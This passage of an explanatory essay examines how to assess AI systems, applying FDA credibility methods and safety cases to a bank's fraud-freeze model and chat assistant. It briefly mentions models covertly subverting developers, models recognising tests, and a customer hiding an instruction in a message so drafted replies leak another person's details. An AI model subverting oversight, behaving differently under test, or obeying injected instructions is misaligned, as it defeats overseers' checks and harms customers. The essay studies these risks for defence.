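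Butler and Finelli's warning about independence applies here too. The model and the rule may well both wrongly flag a customer who buys a new phone on holiday and then pays for a villa. If 10% of the accounts that one wrongly flags are also wrongly flagged by the other, the joint rate is 1 in 1,000. The bank has to test the pair together to measure this overlap, and a convincing test needs almost as many cases as before. The pair will also miss more thefts, because either check can now prevent a freeze. Still, a simple rule has one great advantage over a second language model, because the bank can read it and work out in advance where it will fail.

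Extra development work is another partial substitute. Independent test design, careful records of changes and attempts to find weaknesses by fooling the model all make failures less likely. The bank should do more of this work for the freezes than for the drafted replies. It should not use the work to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how much the work reduces failures.

The FDA's grid implies that a higher risk tier should mean more evidence. This is right for the bank's wrongful freezes, because a month of tests could change the decision either way. But when the evidence that would justify a use is out of reach, the use should be refused, because asking for more evidence does harm. A team that needs 600,000 graded conversations and can grade only 2,000 will grade the 2,000, write a longer report and present it as strong evidence. The use then goes ahead with more paperwork but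 no added protection. OpenAI's framework avoids this at its Critical level by halting development until there are adequate safeguards.

The bank can guard against it by calculating how many tests it needs before it begins. If it can't run that many and can't change the system so that fewer would be enough, it should reject the use. Rejecting the use also has downsides, which the bank should take into account. For the freezes, it could avoid many of them by keeping the one-hour hold.

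The bank can accept a bound of 1 in 100 on missed takeovers as long as its other fraud controls stay in place, because the model then adds to them rather than replacing them. The open chat assistant is a clear case for refusal, because nobody can say what a representative sample of its conversations would be. The bank therefore can't calculate how many tests it needs, and even a million tests without a failure would not show that the next customer's question is safe to answer.

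## Writing the assessment as a safety case

The bank now has a description of each use, a risk rating and a number of tests to run. Somebody still has to decide whether the model may freeze accounts, and test results alone don't explain why it should be allowed to. A safety case sets out every step from the evidence to that conclusion, so that other people can check it. Engineers have worked this way for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

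### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a *top claim*, usually that a system is acceptably safe, and a description of the setting in which the claim holds. The word "acceptably" is needed because no system is free of risk. Its authors then divide the top claim into *sub-claims* until each one is specific enough for evidence to support or contradict it.

A safety case needs an argument connecting the evidence to each claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an argument as a rule that bridges what people know or assume and the claim they are investigating. Suppose the bank claims that the model rarely freezes a legitimate account, and attaches 30,000 tests without a wrongful freeze. The argument is that the test accounts resemble the ones the model will check, that staff could recognise a wrongful freeze, and that the bank is still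 using the version it tested. If any of these is false, the test results don't support the claim, even if they are accurate. Feakins and colleagues found this step missing from an early AI safety case, which attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

Many engineers draw the case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely known format, boxes for claims link down to boxes for arguments, which link down to references to data. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

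A good case also contains rebuttals, or *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the argument between them. For example, the bank may count a takeover as missed only when a customer reports it, but some customers never notice a small theft. The authors can answer a defeater, change the system to remove it, or leave it open where the decision-maker will see it.

### What carries over from the FDA's method

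Most of the FDA's seven steps have a place in a safety case.

| FDA's method | Safety case | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest and context of use | Stated setting | Close, but the setting also includes the people and systems around the model |
| Model risk | Confidence required in the top claim | Partial; safety cases have no common scale for it |
| Credibility plan and report | Evidence | Close, but the safety case adds the written argument |
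| Deviations and limitations in the report | Defeaters | Weak; the sponsor doesn't have to look for reasons to doubt the claim |
| Adequacy decision | Acceptance of the remaining risk | Partial; a safety engineer may have to reduce the risk further |
| None | Hazard identification | Missing |
| None | Arguments about misuse | Missing |

The setting is wider because the harm from a system often depends on things outside the model. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the parts they are responsible for. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too big, the engineers must answer for risks they can't control. For the account freezes, the bank should include its telephone helpline, because a wrongful freeze that staff lift in an hour does far less harm than one that lasts a weekend.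 A context of use written for the FDA would describe the model and the other evidence about the account, but probably not the helpline.

The rules for acceptance also differ. Under the FDA's method, a model that meets its acceptance criteria is normally adequate. British safety regulation uses a stricter rule, "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that the risk's owner must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A bank that followed this rule could pass every test and still have to add a cheap safeguard.

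The largest gap in the FDA's method is hazard identification. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and safety engineers list the hazards first. A sponsor following the FDA's method starts from a question that the model helps to answer, and so considers mainly the harm from a wrong answer. Kapusta and colleagues use the top claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. The FDA's method is well suited to assessing the intended outcomes but covers only some of the risks.

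Suppose a woman's former partner knows her username and repeatedly tries to log in to her bank account from a new phone. The model treats this as an attempted takeover and freezes the account. Someone was trying to get in, so a grader would probably mark the freeze as correct. But the man has cut her off from her money, and he can do it again. An accuracy test would not reveal this problem, however many accounts it included, because the model did what the bank wanted.

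Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone will consider an attacker. Long notes that safety assurance usually focuses on harm from intended use and leaves out adversarial use, and Feakins and colleagues add that safety and security cases have historically been separate. Safety and security need different evidence. A failure rate measured on last month's customers predicts little about an attacker, who will look for things those customers didn't do. The bank has to pay people to attack the system, and the best result it can report is that skilled attackers found no way in during the time they had.

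### Safety cases for the most capable models

Researchers began to adapt safety cases to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in earnest in 2024. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) lists 16 arguments that developers could combine. It rates each on whether developers could make it soon, how much confidence it could provide, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument receives the top rating on all three.

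One common type of argument in a safety case is the *inability argument*, that a model can't cause a harm even if somebody wants it to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used this argument in an early template for cyberattacks. The developer identifies the ways a model could contribute to an attack, designs tasks to test each one, and argues that a model that fails the tasks lacks the ability. Another early safety case sketch relied on controls around the model instead.

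Clymer and colleagues' safety cases covered only catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covered companies that develop frontier models but not those that build products on them. The bank falls outside both scopes, because the worst loss it has considered for a single customer is $40,000 and it is a deployer.

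Feakins and colleagues find the severity limit inconsistent. They question why a model that sometimes pursues the wrong goal should count as a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. They also object that developers write these cases after training, mostly from tests in which nothing bad happened. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they stayed in the air during a test. If AI developers use the name "safety case" without the techniques behind it, the success of safety cases in other industries is no longer a reason to use them for AI.

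That last point is right, but the comparison with aircraft is limited because an aircraft engineer usually knows what a thicker wing spar will do, while a developer who removes some documents from the training data has a much weaker idea of how the model will behave afterwards. Careful development therefore supports a weaker conclusion for AI, and the assessment has to rely more on tests.

Habli, one of the three, had already proposed an alternative with other colleagues in 2025. Their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") covers the whole system in its setting, whether the AI in it is narrow or general-purpose. *Balanced* means considering safety alongside matters such as privacy and fairness, *integrated* means combining social and technical evidence in one argument, and *grounded* means keeping established safety practices, including matching effort to risk. This is a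 better template for the bank than the early frontier cases, because the bank's risks come from how it uses the model as much as from the model's abilities. Somebody still has to describe the setting, however, so the BIG argument doesn't solve the problem of undefined uses.

Inability arguments have also become harder to make as models have improved. For instance, once OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it could no longer argue that the model was unable to carry out serious attacks, and had to argue from safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) extends an earlier Google DeepMind case that relied on a model's inability. Many of the defeaters it lists would defeat an argument from inability alone, but weaken the extended case less because it also relies on safeguards.

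### How confident the authors can be

A safety case with several sub-claims can look more certain than it is. Suppose the top claim depends on six sub-claims, and the team writing the case is 95% sure of each. If errors in the sub-claims are independent, the team should be about 74% sure that all six are true. Without that assumption, the figure could be as low as 70%. Breaking the top claim into sub-claims can therefore reveal doubt that a single overall judgement would have hidden.

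*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and Krook, 2025) tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyberattacks. The estimates were difficult to make, though working on them improved the case itself. To make them repeatable, the paper used a Delphi method, in which panelists give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. All the panelists were language models. Other people can rerun the panel and read its reasoning, but models with similar training may agree because they share a mistake.

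Their other proposals are easier to adopt. They suggest how to rank defeaters, so that developers investigate the important ones first, and how to report confidence to executives. The bank could do both without numbers by telling the executive which unresolved doubt would change the decision if it proved justified.

Two claims in a safety case may appear to have independent support when they rest on the same evaluation method. A flaw in that method would undermine both. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* identifies this shared reliance as a defeater.

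### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to an earlier stage of development. It proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI expects it to be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability.

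The guidelines include technical safeguards, operational rules and procedures for investigating incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would also track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition at which the work can't proceed. The guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. They partly address the complaint that developers write safety cases too late, but a safety case for a training run can't show that a bank's chat assistant gives good advice.

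OpenAI soon began to require safety cases for some of its own work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported in November that researchers have to link every research job that runs AI agents to an approved safety case. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the following week, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. In about six weeks, OpenAI had gone from describing safety cases as a distant ideal to approving them routinely. The approved documents are probably less rigorous than the safety cases OpenAI had in mind in September, so an outsider can't conclude much from a job having an approved safety case.

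Some related claims are public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post, lists four that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI, in work that OpenAI describes as complementing its safety cases. They concern *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
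- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If OpenAI couldn't detect subversion, its records would show no attempts whether or not there had been any.

### A case for the account freezes

The bank's top claim could be that automatic freezes do not expose customers to unacceptable risk in the stated setting. That setting is personal accounts only, about 1,000 checks a day, the current version of the model and its instructions, and the bank's other fraud controls still running. Before testing, the bank defines unacceptable risk as more than 36 wrongful freezes a year, or wrongful freezes that customers can't get lifted quickly. It then needs evidence for six sub-claims.

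| Sub-claim | Evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely freezes a legitimate account | A month of background tests on live accounts | No wrongful freeze in 30,000 legitimate accounts |
| The model misses few takeovers | Takeovers that customers report from the same month | No miss in 300 |
| Customers can get a wrongful freeze lifted quickly | Staff pose as frozen customers and ring the helpline at all hours | Access back within two hours in all 300 calls |
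| A faulty update can't freeze accounts in bulk | Engineers send 500 false takeovers to a safe copy of the system | The system stops at 50 freezes a day and alerts staff |
| The model can't act outside the setting | An engineer uses its credentials to try to freeze a business account, close an account and move money | The system refuses every attempt |
| Outsiders can't easily cause or prevent a freeze | Hired attackers try for two weeks | The bank has closed every route they found, and they have failed to reopen it |

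The FDA's method would lead the bank to the first two rows. It might also produce the third and fourth as controls, but the last two come from asking what else could go wrong.

The British rule would require safeguards like the limit of 50 freezes a day. The bank expects about 10 real takeovers a day, so the limit would rarely interfere with normal work. It costs almost nothing, and it works however badly the model fails. No reasonable number of tests on the current version could give the same protection against a bad update.

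The attackers may well discover, as the former partner did, that repeated failed logins lead to a freeze. The bank could then change the model's instructions so that failed logins count as a takeover only if somebody has also got into the account. This would change the model's behaviour, so the bank would have to start the 30,000 tests again. It should therefore hire the attackers before running the long test, although a team that thinks mainly about accuracy would probably run the long test first.

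One defeater will remain open, because some customers never notice a theft. The bank could ring a sample of customers and ask whether they recognise their recent payments, but unnoticed thefts are presumably so rare that the sample might contain none. The safety case should include this doubt next to the figure for missed takeovers.

If every threshold is met, a named executive decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Based on the upper bounds from the tests, this is up to 36 wrongful freezes a year and about as many missed takeovers. If the model wrongly flags even one legitimate account during the month, the first sub-claim fails. The bank then keeps the one-hour hold with human review, corrects the fault and tests again.

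### A case for the open chat assistant

The bank can't write the first row of that table for the open assistant, because it has no representative sample of questions. Instead of arguing that the assistant is reliable for this use, the bank has to argue that it is unable, or very unlikely, to cause specific harms. The bank first lists those harms, then makes a separate claim about each one.

| Harm | Claim | Evidence |
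|---|---|---|
| The assistant moves a customer's money | Unable | It has no connection to the payment system; an engineer tries to make a payment with its credentials |
| It reveals another customer's details | Unable | It can't open any customer's records; an engineer tries |
| It tells a fraudster how the bank's security checks work | Unable | The bank keeps its procedures out of everything the assistant can read; hired attackers question it |
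| It starts a panic about deposit protection | Unlikely | The bank gives a fixed answer; staff test hundreds of ways of asking |
| It gives a wrong deadline, and a customer loses a house purchase | Unlikely | No wrong deadline in 300 staged conversations |
| It helps somebody to develop a weapon | Unlikely | The provider's tests against its capability thresholds, and its safeguards |

The claims of inability are the most convincing because they don't depend on what customers ask. But they cover only the dangers that come from the access the bank has given the assistant, and the assistant can give somebody terrible advice without any access.

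Starting from the harm makes the "unlikely" claims much easier to test. Staff would have to grade 600,000 ordinary conversations to show that customers lose $40,000 fewer than 12 times a year. Suppose all these losses come from wrong deadlines, and about 240 conversations a year concern a deadline for a house purchase. An assistant that caused 12 losses a year would be giving a wrong deadline in at least 5% of those conversations. It would almost certainly make a mistake in 300 staged ones, so the bank would discover the fault in a few days. If an improved version made no mistakes in 300, the bank could expect no more than two or three wrong deadlines a year.

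This result depends on the figure of 240, which is a guess. Many customers ask how long a transfer takes without mentioning the house, so the real number may be several times higher. The staged conversations may also be clearer than real ones, or so artificial that the model recognises them as tests.

The bigger weakness is the step from the six harms to the top claim. Even if the bank proves all six sub-claims, the assistant could still ruin somebody's divorce settlement or tell a customer to ignore a tax demand. The bank can add these to the list, but customers will soon ask about something else. The evidence would show that the assistant is unlikely to cause six particular harms, which is useful but doesn't establish that it is acceptably safe. An executive should refuse the top claim for the open assistant, but could use most of the evidence for the restricted one, where the list of possible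 harms is much shorter.

### The risk of writing what everyone wants to hear

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She thinks engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. The bank could make the same mistake if it took a year without complaints as evidence that its drafting tool was safe,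 since a customer who receives a wrong answer may never find out.

Critics of AI safety cases have similar worries. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development. They agree that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document written to approve what the company has already decided to do. This is a fair defence of good safety cases, but developers can wrongly believe that their case is good enough, as the team that wrote the Nimrod case presumably did.

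Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to make authors concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But the Ministry rejected them as a replacement for safety cases, which doesn't show that having both is a bad idea. An executive who reads the best arguments for and against the freezes is likely to ask better questions.

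Defeaters are a milder version of the same remedy, and they can work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* withdrew one step about human oversight from its case during preparation because the step lacked evidence. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's training guidelines include written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. The post welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they rely on lists of known problems.

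All of these methods are weak if the people who write the case also choose the objections. A team that never thought of the former partner won't list him as a defeater. The bank should give a second team the same access and ask it to argue that the freezes are unsafe. It can also test its reviewers by planting a flaw in a draft of the case, such as test results from an older version of the model, and seeing whether anyone notices.

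Another objection applies even when safety cases are written honestly. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue, so companies would carry on much as before, but with the reviewers' approval. He would prefer direct limits on AI development while researchers work out how to assess the risks.

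This objection is persuasive for models that could cause a catastrophe, because the evidence for the most important claims is thin and a mistake could be irreversible. It is much weaker for the account freezes, because their main harms are familiar and the bank can count them and lift a freeze. A regulator could sensibly accept a safety case for the freezes and refuse to rely on one for the next frontier training run.

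### When to rate the risk

Under the FDA's framework, the sponsor rates the risk before collecting any evidence. The rating leads to thresholds that the sponsor can't adjust later, which helps against confirmation bias. Suppose the bank found two wrongful freezes in its 30,000 tests. A team without a fixed threshold could easily call this excellent, but it supports a bound of only about 1 in 4,800, roughly half as strict as the bank wanted. Safety cases have no common scale for how convincing they must be, so the FDA's practice of settling this early is worth adopting.

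However, assessors should look for possible harms before rating them, because they can rate only the harms that somebody has already thought of, and a low rating discourages people from looking for others. The drafted replies have a medium rating for errors that staff fail to correct. Nobody has yet asked whether a customer could hide an instruction in a message so that the draft includes another person's account details. If the bank lowered the rating to "low" because staff edited carefully, it would probably never check for this.

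Safety engineers also use risk to decide how strict their requirements should be, but they identify the hazards first. The bank should likewise list the hazards first, then rate each one, set the thresholds and run the tests. For the freezes, this adds perhaps a week of work before the rating.

For the open assistant, the bank can rate each harm on the list but not the assistant as a whole. It can rate consequence much as before, but the influence rating doesn't work for misuse, because a fraudster makes the decision. It would be more useful to estimate how much easier the assistant makes the fraud than a search engine or an accomplice would.

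Ratings are least useful for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite, so no reduction in probability would make the risk (severity multiplied by probability) acceptable. A developer that rates such a harm as "high" still has to decide whether any evidence it could realistically collect would justify going ahead.

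## Keeping the assessment current and having it checked

The bank's safety case for the account freezes holds only for one version of the model, about 1,000 checks a day, and the current set of other fraud controls. Any of these could change next week, possibly without the bank doing anything. The bank also rated the risk and judged the evidence itself. The FDA addresses both problems in medicines by expecting sponsors to plan for changes and by having the power to refuse a submission that doesn't convince it.

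### Planning for a model that changes

Most AI models in drug submissions are used once. A sponsor uses the model to analyse a finished trial, and later changes to the model don't affect the result. But some models, especially in factories, stay in use for years. For these, FDA's draft guidance recommends *life cycle maintenance*, which means planned activities to keep the model fit for its context of use as the model or its surroundings change.

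Suppose the manufacturer of Drug B switches to a supplier whose vials have slightly thicker glass. The camera system's model hasn't changed, but it may now misjudge the fill level. Under the draft, the manufacturer should already have chosen which performance measures to monitor, how often to check them and what result would trigger a retest. It then repeats as much of the credibility assessment as the model's risk and the change in performance require, which may include retraining the model. If a change to the model affects its performance, the manufacturer reports the change to the FDA.

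The detailed plan stays with the factory's quality records, where inspectors can read it, and a summary goes into the marketing application. A sponsor can also use the application to agree with the regulator in advance which changes it may make without asking again. As with the acceptance criteria, the draft contains no figures, so the sponsor has to propose how often to check and how large a drop in performance matters.

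The rules for medical devices go further. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise such changes before they happen. According to Covington, the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates a version from December 2024. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, describes three parts:

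- a description of the modifications, which sets out what will change
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce each change
- an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will reduce the risks

The company sets the protocol's acceptance criteria in advance. If it follows the plan exactly, it can release the new version without another submission. Healthcare Dive notes that the changes must also stay within the device's intended use.

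In the December 2024 text, FDA explains that a company's deviation from its plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and that the agency could seize devices or seek an injunction. A retrained model that misses a performance criterion in the plan can count as a deviation. The threat of these penalties gives the company a reason to keep to the criteria it wrote.

The bank could write a similar plan for changes it makes to the freezes. Every quarter it might add descriptions of new fraud methods to the model's instructions. The plan would require the model, using the new instructions, to make no errors on 30,000 recent legitimate accounts and 300 recent takeovers. If it failed, the bank would keep the old instructions.

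### When the provider changes the model

A change control plan is meant to be written by the company that makes the changes. The bank can't describe the provider's next update in advance, but it can still write the protocol by committing to a test that any new version must pass before it freezes a real account.

This works only if the bank finds out about the update in time. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in another company's model, and has suggested contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Innolitics recommends that device makers negotiate notice of changes and *version pinning*, which keeps a customer on one version until it chooses to move. In 2024 the firm also proposed rerunning a fixed test every night, in case a cloud provider changed the model without warning.

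A nightly test takes little effort and can show when the bank needs to repeat the long test, but it can't replace the long test. Suppose the bank reruns the same 700 legitimate accounts and 300 past takeovers every night, and about five decisions normally change because the model's output varies. If 40 decisions change one night, the model has almost certainly changed, even if none of the new decisions is obviously wrong. The test is much worse at detecting a small rise in wrongful freezes. If an update doubled the rate from the bank's limit of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the 700 legitimate accounts would still contain no wrongful freeze on about 87% of nights.

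Version pinning gives the bank limited time. The full test takes a month, and customers then need a few weeks to report thefts, so the old version must stay available for at least two months after the new one appears. The bank also needs a fallback. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a provider may discontinue a model, restrict certain applications or cut off access after a change in law. The bank could keep its old fraud rules in working order and have enough trained staff to review the holds.

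Separate assessments waste a lot of effort when many deployers use the same model. If 200 banks each ran 30,000 tests on an update, they would run six million tests, many of them on similar accounts. Small banks would probably skip the work. The provider could instead run a shared test on cases from many banks, leaving each bank to test only what is specific to its own customers and instructions. The provider could also release the update to five banks first. A fault that makes the model flag too many accounts would then affect only those banks' customers, and the provider could correct it before the other 195 switched.

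### When users change the use

A plan that responds only to new versions will not detect when customers start asking the restricted chat assistant about inheritance tax, because nobody has altered the model, its instructions or its access. Lenz identifies a similar gap in the rules for device makers. The rules require verification after release when the design changes, but a generative device's performance may drift without a design change.

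The bank has to look at the conversations. Employees could read a random 500 each month and count how many fall outside the published terms and help pages. If the number rises from 10 to 30, customers have probably found a new use. The bank can then block it, or treat it as a new context of use and start again from the question of interest. Rerunning the old test would not help, because it contains no questions about inheritance tax.

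In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The bank could start with this list.

| Trigger | How the bank notices | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes or withdraws the model | Notice under the contract; the nightly test | Stays on the old version and runs the full test on the new one, or uses the fallback |
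| The bank changes the instructions, filters or tools | Its own change log | Repeats the tests that the change could affect, including the test of what the model can access |
| Errors pass a set limit | Complaints, reversed freezes, graded samples | Limits the use at once, then investigates |
| The inputs change, for example through a new type of fraud | Fraud reports; comparison with the test cases | Adds recent cases and retests |
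| Users find a new use | Monthly sample of conversations | Blocks it or assesses it from step 1 |
| Other evidence weakens | Staff catch fewer planted errors; the bank retires another fraud control | Rates the influence again |
| Volume rises sharply | Monthly counts | Works out the number of tests again |
| Another deployer reports a serious failure | Provider, supervisor or press | Checks whether the same failure could happen at the bank |
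| A year passes without any of these | Calendar | Checks that the other triggers still work |

Suppose the bank reverts to one-hour holds whenever it finds three wrongful freezes in a week. If the true rate is exactly at the third row's limit of 1 in 10,000, chance alone will set off this trigger about once every 30 weeks, which the bank can probably tolerate. If the rate rises tenfold, the trigger has a 97% chance of going off in the first week. If the rate only doubles, the chance is about 16% a week. A stricter trigger would detect small increases sooner but would cause more false alarms.

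These checks are manageable for the freezes but much harder for agents, which may act thousands of times between reviews. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that document-based audits done at a single point in time can't keep up with such systems. They propose copying cybersecurity, where companies moved from periodic checklists to continuously monitoring whether their protections work. Their framework turns evidence from many tools into passes and failures, then combines these into a current verdict on each claim, system and organisation. They demonstrated it on Microsoft 365 Copilot, using the Australian government's AI guardrails.

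The approach suits claims that a computer can check. A program can confirm every minute that an agent has no access to payments. It can also confirm that an employee approved each freeze, but the check would pass even if the employee spent two seconds on the decision. The evidence for the framework is thin so far. It reached a high level on a benchmark of readiness for continuous assurance, but the researchers built the benchmark themselves.

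### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

In its discussion paper on generative devices, the FDA asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" if companies monitored their products more closely after release. This monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift.

Innolitics makes the strongest case for this. It argues that a pre-release study measures one version of a model on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. Monitoring can reveal failures nobody could have predicted, and it continues as the model and its users change. The argument about unpredicted failures is sound, despite the firm's commercial interest. It applies especially to general-purpose AI, because developers can reliably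 learn what customers ask only from real customers.

How much harm a fault does before anyone notices depends on the use. Suppose a fault causes a serious error in 1 case out of 1,000, in both the account freezes and the restricted chat assistant. The model would wrongly freeze about one account a day. Most of those customers would ring the bank, so the bank would reach its limit of three after roughly three days. The assistant holds about 38,000 conversations a week and would give about 38 seriously wrong answers, but few customers would know. If employees graded a random 200 conversations a week, they would have an 18% chance of finding any of these errors in a given week. Finding the first would take more than five weeks on average, by which time about 210 customers would have received a seriously wrong answer.

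Monitoring can therefore replace some of the earlier evidence when failures are easy to see, the harm is reversible and the bank can stop the system quickly. Wrongful freezes come fairly close to meeting these conditions, particularly if the bank begins with a small group of customers. Missed takeovers don't, because the bank may learn of a theft only weeks later, when the money has gone. The bank would need strong evidence before releasing the chat assistant because later monitoring is weak.

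The FDA is already testing something like this trade in a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies collect real-world data while exempt from the usual requirement for authorisation before release. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. This product is difficult to monitor because a patient who gets worse may stop answering the phone, so the company would also have to follow up the people who leave.

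The trade also depends on companies doing the monitoring. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* calls for recurrent monitoring at the places that use a system. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but in her experience this is "not always happening". AdvaMed, the device makers' association, has opposed universal monitoring requirements for AI devices, arguing that existing quality rules already provide robust mechanisms. MedTech Dive reports that other industry groups took a similar position. If the FDA accepted less evidence before release and didn't require universal monitoring, it could end up with less evidence overall.

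Lenz points out that the FDA has offered a similar trade before, in guidance on the benefits and risks of devices, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. That reluctance is reasonable, because a company has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell its product, but after release the regulator has to act against a product that patients use and that earns money, often with incomplete data. The bank's executives would face the same pressure if they had to switch off an assistant that had replaced half the call centre. They should therefore decide before launch what result would make them switch it off, and who can do so without asking permission.

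### Who can say no

A sponsor rates the risk of its own model, but the FDA can disagree, inspect the factory and refuse to authorise the drug. Inspections matter because a company may not know its own weaknesses. Purolea, the drug maker that relied on AI agents, didn't know that it had to validate its manufacturing process, so it would have been very unlikely to list the lack of validation in a self-assessment.

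A bank or an AI provider can hire outsiders to examine its work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits from assurance in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. An audit mostly examines a system's results after deployment and looks for violations. Assurance, as they use the word, starts earlier, also examines how people built and run the system, and is meant to help them improve it. Their process includes interviews with everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and a scale for rating how well the organisation follows good practice at each stage.

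Kim and colleagues tried the process on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts. The process uncovered problems specific to each system, which is encouraging, but two cases can't show that assurance prevents harm. The paper also describes a dilemma for any such scheme, because an internal assessor may have a conflict of interest, while an external one may not see important data. Training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage.

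An outside assessor hired by the bank could catch an honest team's mistakes, such as leaving customers who have moved abroad out of the test set. The assessor has much less power over a bank that wants a favourable report, because the bank can limit the assessor's access, ignore the findings or hire someone else next year. A regulator doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill in this way.

The arrangements behind general-purpose models vary a great deal in how close they come to the FDA's position.

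The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives it much of the FDA's power to see evidence and act on it. But a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission usually has to find a problem before it can have the model restricted or withdrawn.

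The US states of Illinois and California have turned to audit laws. An audit requires a developer to show its work to someone outside the company, but it isn't an approval. How much it achieves depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, which records the auditor can read, and what happens after a bad report. According to Kim and colleagues, audits of AI systems have rarely led to real accountability, partly because auditors focus on a model's outputs and don't see how the organisation around it works.

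The White House accord of September 2026, signed by six technology companies, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord. Anthropic also committed that month to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could learn things that an annual inspector would miss, because they can watch decisions as people make them. However, they are there by the company's invitation. They would be much closer to inspectors if they could publish their findings without the company's consent and the company could not dismiss them for doing so.

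The bank is unusual in already having a supervisor, whose examiners can visit and demand records. Its provider may have no comparable supervisor outside the EU. The bank's examiners could therefore question how the bank tested the freezes, but they would struggle to find out why the provider's last update made the model worse. A confidential file lodged with the supervisor, like the FDA's proposed master files, would help.

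### The debate over an FDA for AI

Some people would extend *approval regulation* from medicines to AI. Under this system, a company can't sell a product until it has run the required experiments and a public body has granted permission based on the results.

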